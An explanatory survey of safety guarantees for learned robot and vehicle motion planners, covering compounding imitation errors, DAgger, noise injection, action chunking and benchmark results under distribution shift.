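# Safety guarantees for planners learned from demonstrations: distribution shift and multimodal outputs

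## Learned planners and what a safety guarantee promises

A motion planner is the part of a robot or automated vehicle that computes where the machine will go over the next few seconds. For decades engineers wrote planners by hand, as search procedures or optimisation problems. A learned planner is a model trained on demonstrations to map observations to a planned motion. Demonstrations are recordings of an expert, which may be a human driver, a person guiding a robot arm or an existing controller. Learned planners can work directly from camera images and can learn skills that nobody has managed to write down as rules. But demonstrations show only what the expert did in the situations the expert met, and they don't specify what the machine must never do. Researchers working on safety guarantees try to specify this, along with the conditions under which the guarantee holds.

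### From recording to executed action

A planner sits between perception and control. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) isolates the planner's role by swapping different planners into one driving system, UniAD, and keeping the rest fixed. In each cycle, the planner receives the detected road users with forecasts of their motion, the drivable area, the car's speed and a navigation command such as "left". It returns six waypoints half a second apart, covering three seconds of motion, and a controller turns these into steering and braking. The next cycle produces a new plan from fresh sensor data, so the car normally drives only the beginning of each plan. Control engineers call this receding-horizon planning. In the classical version described in *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff et al., 2021), the controller optimises a whole sequence of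 inputs, applies the first, and solves the problem again from the state it has reached. The horizon, written H, is the number of decision steps in a task or plan.

Behaviour cloning is the plainest way to train such a planner. Engineers cut the recordings into pairs, each made of an observation and the action the expert took, and fit a model by supervised learning to reproduce the action from the observation. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, write the training problem in this form:

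π̂ = the policy π that minimises the average of ℓ(π(s), a) over the recorded pairs (s, a)

Here s is a recorded state, a is the expert's action and ℓ is a loss that measures the mismatch between the model's output and a. Researchers call the model a policy when it outputs actions directly. The formula has no term for collisions. With a squared-error loss, a 10 cm error adds the same loss on an empty road as it does beside a wall.

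Once trained, the policy runs in a loop. In *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023), the policy takes the last few observations and predicts a sequence of future actions. The robot executes part of that sequence, called an action chunk, without new observations, and then the policy predicts again. Chunks make the motion more consistent from step to step, but the robot cannot react to anything until the chunk ends.

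Look's comparison shows how this can go wrong. In one scenario, run in a simulator that renders camera images from reconstructed real drives, a car stands still 20 m ahead. UniAD's learned planner keeps driving and hits it after 4 seconds. A textbook planner, which searches for a path and then optimises the trajectory along it, passes the car on the left. Over 80 scenarios with a standing car, the learned planner hit it in 31 and the textbook planner in 13. Both used the same perception model, so the planner accounts for the difference. Explicit rules alone evidently do not guarantee safety either, since the textbook planner still crashed in some scenarios.

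Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis, adds a separate onboard layer that monitors every trajectory its driving system proposes. This layer is also AI-based, so stating how often it lets a dangerous plan through requires separate evidence.

### Several valid motions

Suppose a point robot drives towards an obstacle 1 m wide. In half of the demonstrations, the expert passed 1 m to the left of the obstacle's centre, and in the other half, 1 m to the right. Let y be the robot's sideways position in metres, measured from the obstacle's centre, when it draws level with the obstacle. The demonstrations then have y = −1 (left) or y = +1 (right), and any y between −0.5 and 0.5 is a collision.

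A probability distribution like this one, with several separate peaks, is called multimodal. (The word has an unrelated meaning for models that combine text and images.) Each peak is a mode, and its share of the probability is its mode weight, here one half for each side. Real tasks have this structure too. For example, Chi and colleagues' robot arm can go round either side of a T-shaped block to push it into place.

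Planners differ in how much of this multimodal structure their output can represent. The simplest planners return a single predicted action or trajectory for each observation, so they cannot represent a choice between several. *Hyper-DP3* (2026) notes that behaviour cloning often averages the modes, which sometimes produces unsafe motion.

A Gaussian mixture is a weighted sum of bell curves. In *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, Jun and Joa (2026) assign one curve to each candidate manoeuvre. Each curve has a mean trajectory, a spread and a mode weight, and the weights add up to one. A mixture is attractive because these weights can be read directly. The paper's parking simulations have four modes, one per parking goal. The mixture is built from policies trained by trial and error, not from demonstrations, but the output has the same form.

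A latent-variable model draws a random code and decodes it, together with the observation, into a trajectory, so different codes can give different manoeuvres. *DRIFT* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2026) generates 48 proposals in a compact space of trajectory codes and combines them into the one trajectory that the car drives.

A diffusion policy begins with a random sample and removes noise from it step by step until an action sequence remains. Flow policies are similar but move the sample along a learned velocity field. NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo plans this way. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), it turns Gaussian noise into acceleration and curvature values, and those into a future trajectory. In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), generating the trajectory takes under 9 of the 99 milliseconds of a full planning pass. Such a generator does not list its modes, and because it is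 smooth, it can leave some probability on invalid motions between them. *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026) reports that Alpamayo 1.5 can sample several trajectories for one scene, but that the released version attaches no likelihood or score to any of them. Estimating how often it would pass on the left therefore requires drawing samples and counting.

Driving systems also contain multimodal forecasts of what other road users will do. A prediction module might give a pedestrian a 90% chance of waiting at the kerb and a 10% chance of stepping out. These forecasts are easy to confuse with the planner's own multimodal output, especially since some systems produce both at once. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes one such system, Diffusion Planner, which models the car's own plan and the neighbouring vehicles'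 motion in a single network. The car can choose one mode of its own plan and drop the others, but it cannot choose which forecast mode occurs, so a safe plan has to handle each one that is likely enough to count. Unlike a forecast probability, a planner's weight of one half on "pass on the left" records how often experts went left, which is no evidence that the left side is free today. The obstacle in the example stands still, so the only modes there are the robot's own options.

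### Constraints and violations

A safety constraint is a set of allowed states, and a violation occurs when the system leaves that set. Brunke and colleagues give a self-driving car's lane as an example. Limits on actions, such as a maximum steering angle, are likewise sets of allowed actions. Some rules fit this definition less easily. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) mentions a limit on average speed over a period, which can't be checked from position and speed at a single moment. In such cases, one can label whole trajectories as safe or unsafe, or add the running average to the state and keep the simple definition.

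A state can satisfy the constraints now and still make a later violation unavoidable. A car travelling towards a wall at 15 m/s from 5 m away has not hit anything yet, but it cannot brake in time. For this reason, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, tie safety to sets of states from which the constraints remain satisfied at all future times.

The violation probability is the probability that the system breaks a constraint at least once in a stated run, under a stated distribution of situations. With S for the allowed set and x₁, …, x_H for the states of the run, it is

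P(x_k lies outside S for at least one k from 1 to H).

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires the trajectory to remain in the safe set over the entire horizon with probability at least 1 − δ.

The guarantee applies to a whole run, and the violation rate per step can look far better than the rate per run. At ten decisions a second, a run of 100 seconds has 1,000 steps. If each step had an independent 0.1% chance of a violation, about 63% of runs would contain at least one. If the violations were all concentrated in the same few runs, the share could be as low as 0.1%, so the per-step rate alone barely constrains the per-run rate. *Which Configuration Can Do the Job?* (2026), a study of modular robots that split and merge, applies its guarantee to the whole episode, which counts as unsafe if even one of its hundreds of decisions is an unsafe commitment.

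Task success is also distinct from safety. *SafeManip* (2026) checked robot policies against a list of safety properties on the RoboCasa365 benchmark. Depending on the policy, 29 to 42% of runs violated at least one property, and some of those runs still completed the task.

### Three kinds of promise

Under a worst-case guarantee, no disturbance in a specified set can cause a safety violation. Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) use this kind of guarantee in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*. They cap each component of the disturbance at a known limit and require the robot to remain in the safe set at every step, from every starting state in a given region. The guarantee involves no probabilities and does not cover disturbances beyond the limit, such as a stronger gust of wind.

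A guarantee over a distribution of situations limits the probability of a violation when a run's situation is drawn at random from that distribution. The evidence for it is usually a sample of such situations. For instance, *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022) uses a dataset of environments in which the robot can run its policy to bound how often a failure predictor will err in a new environment. The bound applies to the average error rate across environments, not to the error rate in the particular environment the robot is in.

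An average violation probability can hide a situation in which a robot always fails. Suppose a hospital delivery robot meets a half-open glass door in 1 of every 1,000 runs, hits it every time, and completes the other 999 runs perfectly. Its violation probability is 1 in 1,000. A second robot has the same violation probability, but its chance of a collision is 1 in 1,000 on every run, whatever it meets. For a person standing behind the glass door, a collision is certain with the first robot and has a 0.1% chance with the second.

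The average is the sum over situations s of p(s) × P(violation in s), where p(s) is how often s occurs. An average of at most ε therefore guarantees only that the violation probability in situation s is at most ε / p(s), a limit that gets weaker as s gets rarer. If ε and p(s) are both 0.001, the limit is 1, so a violation could happen every time s occurs.

The remaining kind of guarantee closes this gap by limiting the probability of a violation in each situation separately. Axelrod, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2017), in *Provably Safe Robot Navigation with Obstacle Uncertainty*, use a coin toss to argue for such a requirement. On heads the robot takes a path with a collision probability of 1.5ε, and on tails it takes one with 0.5ε. The average is ε, but half the time the robot follows a path whose known collision probability exceeds the limit. They therefore require the collision probability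 to stay below ε under every sequence of observations the robot might receive.

In a second example from their paper, a robot always follows a trajectory whose remaining collision probability is at most 0.3. After safely passing the first obstacle, it switches to a riskier trajectory that again has a collision probability of 0.3. Each plan stays within the limit, but the chance of a collision somewhere along the way is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51. A planner that replans several times a second has many opportunities to take on the full permitted risk again.

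The strength of a per-situation guarantee depends on how finely situations are defined. "Half-open glass door" is a coarser class than "half-open glass door at dusk on a wet floor", and a rate that holds across the coarse class can hide a worse rate in the finer one, as described above. If the description of the situation includes every disturbance and every random draw inside the planner, the outcome is no longer random and the guarantee becomes a worst-case one.

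Reinforcement learning, which trains policies by trial and error, often uses a looser standard, which Schoellig and colleagues describe as a limit on the expected total violation. A tight limit also bounds the probability of a violation. If the expected number of steps outside the allowed set is at most 0.01 per run, then at most 1% of runs can contain a violation. With a limit of five expected steps per run, every run could contain one.

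### Two kinds of distribution shift

Both probabilistic guarantees apply to conditions sampled or modelled beforehand. These can stop matching deployment conditions for two separate reasons.

Environment shift is a change in the world, the sensors or the constraints between training and use. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a delivery drone. Its vision model may have to work at night after training on daytime images. Its pedestrian detector may be used in a country with more pedestrians, or its actuators may slowly wear out until a learned model of the drone's motion is dangerously wrong. Such changes can make current systems fail more often. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark of simulated tabletop tasks, tested 17 robot policies that succeeded in 63.8 to 98.5% of runs under familiar conditions. When the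 testers changed conditions such as object positions, camera views or the robot's starting pose before the run, the range fell to 33.9 to 71.2%. These are success rates, not violation probabilities, but they show that a score under training-like conditions is a poor guide to performance after such changes.

A shift can make an average promise stop holding even if no new kind of situation appears. If the hospital refits its corridors and half-open glass doors appear in 1 run in 10, the first robot's violation probability rises from 0.1% to about 10%, even though the robot hasn't changed. A per-situation promise still holds when known situations become more or less frequent, but it doesn't cover a situation that was never on the list.

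Self-induced shift is a change in the states a planner meets in use, caused by the planner's own errors. It can happen even if the world stays the same. Spencer and colleagues describe a car that learns from a human driver to stop at a yellow light. In the recordings, the driver's previous action almost always predicts the current one, so the model learns to repeat it. If the car then brakes by mistake, braking becomes the previous action, so it brakes again and ends up in a state the human driver never produced. The error on held-out recordings did not reveal this problem, because every recorded state came from the expert's driving. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that a cloned policy can in this way reach states the expert rarely or never visited, where its next action is also likely to be wrong, and that the errors can grow with the length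 of the run.

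## How small imitation errors lead the planner away from its training data

Self-induced shift usually starts with an error that would be harmless on its own. Suppose the robot from the running example is passing the obstacle on the right, where the expert's recorded paths run 1 m from the obstacle's centre. The planner steers slightly too far left, which takes the robot 2 cm closer to the obstacle than those paths. Few recordings, perhaps none, go through this position, so the model has to extrapolate, and its next action is likely to be a little further off. The robot is now 5 cm too close, and even further from the nearest recordings. The expert would have steered back at once, but the expert never drifted, so the recordings contain no example of steering back.

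How far the robot strays from the training data depends on how often the planner errs and whether the resulting deviations grow or shrink. The oldest analysis assumes the worst possible outcome after a mistake.

### Counting mistakes when actions are discrete

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the excess cost of a cloned policy can grow with the square of the horizon. Suppose the planner chooses from a finite list of actions, such as left, straight and right, so that each choice either matches the expert's or doesn't. Let ε be the planner's error rate per step on states that the expert visits. Each step of a run costs between 0 and 1. For example, a step spent off the road might cost 1.

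Until its first mismatch, the planner is in states that the expert would have reached too, and there its error rate is ε. The chance that the first mismatch comes at step t is therefore at most ε. Adding this up over the run gives

P(any deviation from the expert in H steps) ≤ Hε.

After a mismatch the planner could be anywhere, so the analysis assumes that it never recovers and pays the full cost at every remaining step. A mismatch at step t then costs at most H − t + 1, and the expected excess cost is at most

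ε × (H + (H − 1) + … + 1) = ε × H(H + 1)/2,

which is of order H²ε.

None of this requires the mistakes to be independent. If they are, and if the planner really never recovers, one can also calculate exact values and compare them with the bounds. For ε = 0.001:

| Horizon H | Bound on the chance of a deviation, Hε | Exact chance | Bound on the excess cost, H²ε | Exact expected number of lost steps |
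|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 9.5% | 10 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 1,000 | 368 |

A run that is ten times longer loses about 75 times as many steps. At H = 1,000, which is 100 seconds of driving at ten decisions a second, both bounds are trivial, even though the planner matches the expert 99.9% of the time on the expert's own states. A planner that returned to the expert's path after every mistake would get only one step wrong on average in such a run. (A deviation is not yet a collision; getting from one to the other takes further assumptions, which a later section covers.)

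Could a better learning algorithm avoid the factor H²? Ross and Bagnell had an example in which a policy with error rate ε really does lose about H²ε. But Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, point out that behaviour cloning learns this example perfectly from a single demonstration, so it proves nothing about learners in general. They then settle the matter with a harder construction. For every algorithm there is a problem with a finite set of states on which the expected excess cost is at least of order

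(number of states) × H² / (number of demonstrations).

Behaviour cloning achieves this rate when the expert is deterministic, so no algorithm can improve on it in the worst case. The bound holds even if the learner can act and ask the expert what to do in each state it reaches. Some states remain unvisited after any limited number of runs. In those states the learner knows neither the expert's action nor where its own actions lead, and in the example used to prove the bound, a wrong guess spoils the rest of the run. Rajaraman and colleagues give an algorithm that uses known dynamics to reduce H² to H^1.5.

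### Why continuous actions are harder

Steering angles and joint velocities are real numbers, and a learned model practically never reproduces one exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) illustrates this with a function of one variable whose slope is limited. A learner can approximate the function from n exact samples with an error of about 1/n, but its chance of hitting the exact value at a new point is zero. If every mismatch counts as an error, a continuous planner therefore has an error rate of ε = 1, and the bounds for discrete actions are vacuous. The same problem affects later results in which a suitable training loss removes the growth with H for some discrete tasks. An analysis of continuous actions has to track the size of deviations instead of counting mismatches.

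Suppose a 1 mm deviation grows by 10% a step. It reaches 1.1⁶⁰ ≈ 304 mm after 60 steps and exceeds the robot's entire 0.5 m margin after 66. If the deviation shrinks by 10% a step instead, about 0.002 mm is left after 60 steps. Even if the planner adds another 1 mm error at every step, the total stays below 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 mm. In the growing case, better training that makes the initial error ten times smaller delays the collision by only about 24 steps.

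Control engineers call a system stable when the effects of disturbances die away. Simchowitz and colleagues use a strong version of this property. Take two runs of the same system, with different starting states and different actions. After t steps, the distance between them must be at most

C × ρᵗ × (initial distance) + the sum over earlier steps k of C × ρᵗ⁻ᵏ × (difference between the actions at step k),

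where ρ is below 1 and C is at least 1. The shrinking deviation above corresponds to ρ = 0.9, and a C above 1 leaves room for some temporary growth. They assume this property twice. The system must have it when the actions are fixed in advance (open-loop stability), and also when the expert steers (closed-loop stability). The expert and the dynamics are smooth and deterministic as well.

These conditions are very favourable, but they don't cover the system when the imitator steers it, which is how the robot actually runs. The proof uses this gap to construct two systems, A and B, each with its own expert. In the simplest version, the state has two coordinates. The relevant demonstrations vary along only one of them, and there both systems and both experts behave identically. The systems and experts differ in how they respond to a deviation in the other coordinate, but these demonstrations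 contain no such deviations.

If the construction's one free parameter is 0.4, each step multiplies the deviation by 1.4 + a in system A and by −0.9 + a in system B, where a is the strength of the imitator's reaction to such a deviation. Expert A reacts with a = −1.4 and expert B with a = 0.9, so each removes the deviation in a single step. In the wrong system, either reaction multiplies the deviation's size by 2.3 at every step. The deviation shrinks in system A only if a is between −2.4 and −0.4, and in system B only if a is between −0.1 and 1.9. No value satisfies both conditions, and the demonstrations don't show which system is the real one.

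A policy that does nothing would be safe in both systems, because both are stable without control input. But it wouldn't imitate the expert in the coordinate that the demonstrations cover, and imitating the expert there cancels the link between the two coordinates that kept system A stable.

The resulting theorem covers any algorithm that learns only from recordings and returns a smooth policy, either deterministic or with random noise that doesn't depend on the state. For every such algorithm, there is a problem that satisfies all the stability assumptions but where the excess cost is at least of order 1.05ᴴ times the achievable training error, up to a ceiling. For H = 100, this factor is about 130. If the training error is inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations, every additional 100 steps requires about 130 times as many demonstrations to keep this lower bound the same.

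The result is stronger for systems that are stable only while the expert steers. The factor becomes 2ᴴ for a horizon of H steps, so a training error of one in a million grows to order 1 within 20 steps. The theorem here applies to any policy, including ones that change abruptly, act randomly or use the whole history. However, the construction needs a state with at least 43 dimensions for a horizon of 100, and Simchowitz and colleagues describe strategies that avoid this exponential growth in a one-dimensional unstable system.

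Both theorems are worst-case results, showing that such systems exist but not that a given robot is one of them. They also depend on the learner not knowing the dynamics. An engineer who does know the dynamics can, in principle, accept only policies that keep the system stable, which is the starting point for the certificates discussed under formal verification.

Another exception arises when, at each step after the first, the expert's states are spread smoothly in all directions around the usual path instead of lying on a thin line. The execution error of plain behaviour cloning then grows only in proportion to H, provided that the expert stabilises the system, the policies are smooth and the training error is small enough. The system need not be stable by itself. In the example above, spread-out data would have revealed the right value of a.

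Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated their stable construction, measuring how far each policy drifted in the coordinate where the expert stays at zero. Plain behaviour cloning drifted more and more. During training, its error on held-out demonstrations fell while its drift in runs rose, so selecting a model by held-out error would have led to a worse choice. Random actions produced less drift than any learned policy, because the system damps deviations that the policy doesn't amplify. Diffusion policies drifted less than plain cloning, and less still when they executed actions in chunks of four or eight.

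The 1.05ᴴ theorem does not cover these policies, which can be an advantage. For example, a policy could alternate between the reactions of expert A and expert B. In either system, one of the two reactions removes the deviation by the second step. A smooth policy that looks only at the current state cannot alternate in this way.

### Querying the expert on the planner's own states

Ordinary recordings lack examples of recovery, but engineers can collect some. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced an algorithm for this, DAgger (dataset aggregation). Engineers first train a policy on the expert's demonstrations by behaviour cloning. The policy then drives, and the expert gives the right action for every state it reaches. The engineers add these pairs to the dataset, retrain on everything collected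 so far, and repeat.

The guarantee depends on u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uH, at least one of the trained policies has an excess cost of at most uHε plus a constant. Here ε is the error rate that the best single policy achieves over all the states collected, including those where earlier policies went wrong. With u = 5, ε = 0.001 and H = 1,000, the main term, uHε, is 5, compared with the 368 lost steps calculated above.

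If the expert can't recover either, u can be as large as H and the factor H² returns. This can happen when a car is already too close to a wall to brake in time. The lower bound from Rajaraman and colleagues relies on such mistakes, which nobody can undo, so DAgger can work well in practice without contradicting it.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track the kart can fall off. Each round added one lap of data, about 1,000 images with steering commands. More laps by the human expert did not improve behaviour cloning, because the laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries. DAgger's policy stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program, the cloned policy often got stuck directly in front of an obstacle. The expert always jumped from further away, so it never demonstrated how to get out of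 that position.

The method needs an expert who is available throughout training and can name the right action in situations the expert didn't choose. It also needs the unfinished planner to drive. A fall is harmless in a game, but on a road the early rounds would be dangerous. Ross and colleagues let the expert make some of the decisions in those rounds, which reduces the risk but also leaves fewer of the planner's own mistakes in the data.

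### Noise during the demonstrations

Engineers can also push the expert off course and record the recovery. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) analyse a simple version in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. In some demonstrations, the machine adds random noise to each of the expert's commands before executing it, but the recording keeps the command the expert intended. In the running example, the noise would nudge the robot a few centimetres to either side of its path, and the dataset would contain the steering that brings it back.

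They measure the squared distance between the planner's run and the expert's, added up over the steps and capped at each step. If half of the demonstrations are noisy and half are clean, this distance is at most a constant times

(H / σ²) × (training error on the mixed demonstrations),

where σ is the size of the noise. So the error grows in proportion to the horizon at worst, not exponentially. The theorem assumes that the system is stable while the expert steers, that the dynamics and the policies are smooth, and that σ stays below a limit set by that smoothness. It doesn't assume open-loop stability. This doesn't conflict with the 2ᴴ result, which applies to learners that see only the expert's undisturbed runs.

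Zhang and colleagues prove that adding equal noise in all directions of the action is enough, without tailoring it to each direction in which the robot could drift. The planner's errors reach the robot through its commands, as the noise does, so the noise spreads the data most in the directions where errors grow fastest. The noise-free half of the data matters because noise shifts the average path away from the expert's normal one, and a planner trained only on noisy runs can retain an error from this shift however many runs it is trained on.

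In simulations with HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, noise injection performed about as well as DAgger and DART, an older method that adjusts the noise to the planner's errors over several rounds. On a simulated humanoid, DAgger and DART sometimes did worse than plain noise injection. Larger noise helped up to a point. Recording the noisy commands instead of the intended ones led to very poor performance at high noise levels. The experts in these tests were trained policies, not people, so constant disturbance could not bother or injure them.

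Unlike DAgger, the method collects all its data before training, so the unfinished planner never has to drive. However, the expert has to demonstrate on a machine that keeps deviating from commands. Zhang and colleagues note that this may be undesirable for very dexterous tasks, and it would be hard to justify near pedestrians.

### Action chunks and their price

The remaining remedy, executing actions in chunks, requires no change to the demonstrations or the expert's role. It can keep the robot closer to the expert's path even though the robot observes its state less often. A planner that reacts badly to a deviation enlarges it with each reaction, while a system that is stable by itself reduces the deviation between reactions.

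Suppose each new plan can triple a deviation, while the system alone shrinks it by 10% per step. If the planner makes a new plan at every step, the deviation can grow by a factor of 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 per step. If it follows each plan for a chunk of 11 steps, the factor per chunk is at most 3 × 0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.94, so the deviation shrinks from one chunk to the next. The shortest chunk length that guarantees this is log 3 / log(1/0.9) ≈ 10.4, rounded up to 11 steps.

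The theorem of Zhang and colleagues has the same form. If the system is open-loop stable and the chunks are long enough, the planner's distance from the expert's run is at most a constant times its training error, and the constant doesn't grow with H. The required chunk length depends only logarithmically on the strength of the planner's reactions and on C. The theorem also requires the planner to produce its chunks as if it were steering some stable system, though that system need not match the real one.

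Robot arms often come close to open-loop stability because a fast low-level controller tracks the commanded hand position. Zhang and colleagues trained policies on 100 runs of an expert policy in a simulated task of hanging a tool on a frame, and varied how many predicted actions the robot executed before replanning. Executing slightly more actions raised the success rate sharply, while predicting a long sequence and executing only its first action helped much less. HalfCheetah has no such controller, and executing several actions before replanning severely hurt performance there.

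Later work disputes how much of the benefit comes from stability. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) compared chunks with a delayed policy, which computes a new action at every step but from an observation several steps old. On Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated manipulation tasks, single-step policies succeeded in 68.9% of runs, chunks in 89.2% and delayed policies in 94.0%. Lazzati and colleagues argue that an older observation is closer to the training data because fewer errors had accumulated when the robot made it. For smooth dynamics that neither amplify nor shrink deviations by themselves, they prove that a single-step policy's error can grow like 2ᴴ over H steps. Chunks and delays of k steps both lower this to (k + 1) to the power H/k. With H = 100 and k = 10, the factor falls from about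 10³⁰ to 3 × 10¹⁰, which is still too large for a useful guarantee.

Delay explains only part of the advantage of chunked policies over single-step ones. On the tool-hanging task, single-step policies succeeded in 28.0% of runs, delayed policies in 51.6% and chunked policies in 75.2%. Lazzati and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to averaging, because a chunked policy combines predictions made at many different delays. When they chose the delay at random at each step, the success rate rose to 71.8%.

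Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested the stability assumption on twelve simulated manipulation tasks. At each of many states, Goyal added an error of typical size to one action, replayed the remaining actions unchanged and tracked the deviation for 24 steps. The deviation shrank by at least half in 0 to 5.5% of states, depending on the task and on where the states came from. It at least doubled in 3 to 31% of states, and the rest showed no clear change. Most of the growth came in the first few steps, after which the deviation levelled off. Replanning at every step seldom turned growth into shrinkage.

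The definition of stability allows a deviation to grow at first, through the constant C, but requires it to decay eventually. Goyal found clear decay within 24 steps at few states, so the theorem's main assumption looks doubtful on these tasks, even though chunks work well. If deviations persist without growing or decaying, new errors add up linearly rather than exponentially. A planner that adds 1 mm in the same direction at every step would still put the robot 6 cm off after 60 steps, well above the 1 cm limit of the stable example. Goyal recommends explicitly training policies to recover from disturbances.

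Whatever the reason chunks work, the robot does not react to anything new while it carries one out. At ten steps a second, an 11-step chunk lasts 1.1 seconds, in which a robot moving at 1 m/s covers 1.1 m. If a person steps into its path just after the chunk begins, the robot drives that distance as if the path were clear. A delayed policy has a similar weakness, because each of its actions depends on what the sensors recorded several steps earlier. Zhang and colleagues find that chunks longer than the required length bring little extra benefit, so there is no reason to exceed it. Their bound doesn't include the effect of the lag, because it compares the planner with the expert in a world where nothing unexpected happens.

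## Situations that the demonstrations did not contain

The errors in the last section began with an imperfect planner in an unchanged world. Even a planner that matches the expert exactly on every recording can act unsafely when the world changes, because training constrains its output only at the observations in the data.

Suppose that every obstacle in the running example's recordings was 1 m wide, and take only the runs that pass on the right. Let w be the obstacle's width in metres. Training could have produced either of these planners:

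planner A: y = 1

planner B: y = w/2 + 0.5

At w = 1 both planners give y = 1, as the expert did. Both therefore have zero error on the training data and on any held-out recordings from the same place, so the demonstrations provide no basis for choosing between them. If the robot then meets an obstacle 2.4 m wide, whose edge is 1.2 m from its centre, planner B clears it by half a metre and planner A drives into it.

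This limits what a guarantee can cover. Suppose engineers have shown that the violation probability is at most ε in the situations that the data cover, and that a share q of runs falls outside them. Without further assumptions, the data give no limit below 1 for those other runs, so the best available bound is

violation probability over all runs ≤ (1 − q) × ε + q.

With ε = 0.001 and q = 2%, the bound is 2.1%, and making ε smaller hardly lowers it. The true rate may be much lower, since learned planners often act sensibly in new situations. How often they do must be measured, and most of the measurements below come from simulated robot arms.

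### Unfamiliar inputs

A camera image has many thousands of input values instead of a single width, so models that agree on the data can disagree elsewhere in far more ways. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured the consequences for vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and return robot actions. The study started from LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks on which many VLAs succeed more than 90% of the time, and changed one aspect at a time: the camera viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, the lighting, the background, the image noise, the object layout or the wording of the instruction.

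Changing the camera viewpoint caused some of the largest drops in success rate. OpenVLA, an early open model, fell from 76.5% to 0.8%, and π0, a newer model, fell from 94.2% to 13.8%. Some of the changes were not small, although Fei and colleagues call them modest. For example, they moved the external camera up to twice as far away or shifted it around the scene within cones of 15° to 75°.

A version of the model OpenVLA-OFT with both a wrist camera and an external camera succeeded in 56.4% of runs with a new viewpoint, compared with 10.4% for a version with only the external camera. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the external image, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43 to 67% of runs. The wrist camera moves with the gripper, so its close-up view of the object still resembles the demonstrations when someone moves the external camera.

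An arm that fails may simply miss the object without hitting anything, so these figures are only indirect evidence about violations.

### Cues that merely accompany the right action

A planner can also match the expert by relying on the wrong part of a familiar input. Suppose the obstacle always stood on a yellow floor marking during the demonstrations. A planner that steers 1 m to the right of the marking then behaves like one that steers 1 m to the right of the obstacle. If someone moves the obstacle 1 m to the right of the marking, the planner that follows the marking drives into it.

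De Haan and colleagues described this problem in 2019 and called it causal confusion. They pointed out that giving a policy more information can make it worse, because each extra input is another cue it may wrongly rely on. The car that kept braking because it had learned to repeat its previous action has the same problem, except that the planner's own mistake made the cue misleading, rather than a change in the world as here.

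Robot benchmarks have a problem much like the floor marking. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, apart from barely visible changes in where the objects start. A model can therefore score well by replaying a memorised motion. The researchers tested OpenVLA, π0 and its successor π0.5 on altered scenes to find out whether the models do this.

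In one task, testers instructed a robot to pick up a bottle of salad dressing. When they put alphabet soup in the bottle's place, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the gripper closed on air where the bottle usually stood. Replacing the instruction with random letters barely changed the motion. When the testers moved the target object, the arm tended to reach for the object's old position. OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once the displacement exceeded 0.2 in the benchmark's distance units, while π0.5 still had some success up to about 0.4.

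*Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) reports that π0.5 succeeded in 26.8% of LIBERO-PRO runs with moved objects, averaged over the four task groups. A new training method raised this to 39.3%, but most runs still failed. π0.5 succeeded much more often when the objects had a different colour, texture or size (86%) or the instruction was reworded (94.5%).

The two high scores may partly reflect the same weakness. Rewording an instruction has little effect on a model that ignores it. Fei and colleagues found that deleting the instruction left OpenVLA-OFT's success almost unchanged on one of LIBERO's four task groups. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, its success fell to nearly zero. A useful test of robustness therefore has to include changes that alter the correct action, not only changes in appearance.

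### Constraints missing from the demonstrations

Sometimes the planner correctly detects what is new about a situation, but no demonstration shows how to respond to it. For example, demonstrations recorded on an open floor contain no information about what to do when somebody puts a vase on the expert's usual path. That path was safe in every recording, but a planner that follows it perfectly will now break the vase.

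Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) observe in *VLSA* that objects in the original LIBERO scenes rarely get in the arm's way. They built a variant, SafeLIBERO, that places everyday items as obstacles either close to the target object or directly in the arm's path. It has 16 tasks with two obstacle placements each, giving 32 scenarios, and 50 runs per scenario.

In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran π0.5 on SafeLIBERO without a safety filter. The arm touched an obstacle in 64.5% to 95% of runs, depending on the task group and the placement. In the worst case, the robot completed the task in 51% of runs but did so without touching the obstacle in only 5% of runs.

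The test counts any contact as a collision, so nudging a carton counts the same as knocking over a glass. The obstacles also change the camera image, so it is hard to tell whether failures came from a missing constraint or an unfamiliar input. Both probably contributed. Task completion was between 43 and 69%, compared with 96.9% for π0.5 in ordinary LIBERO scenes.

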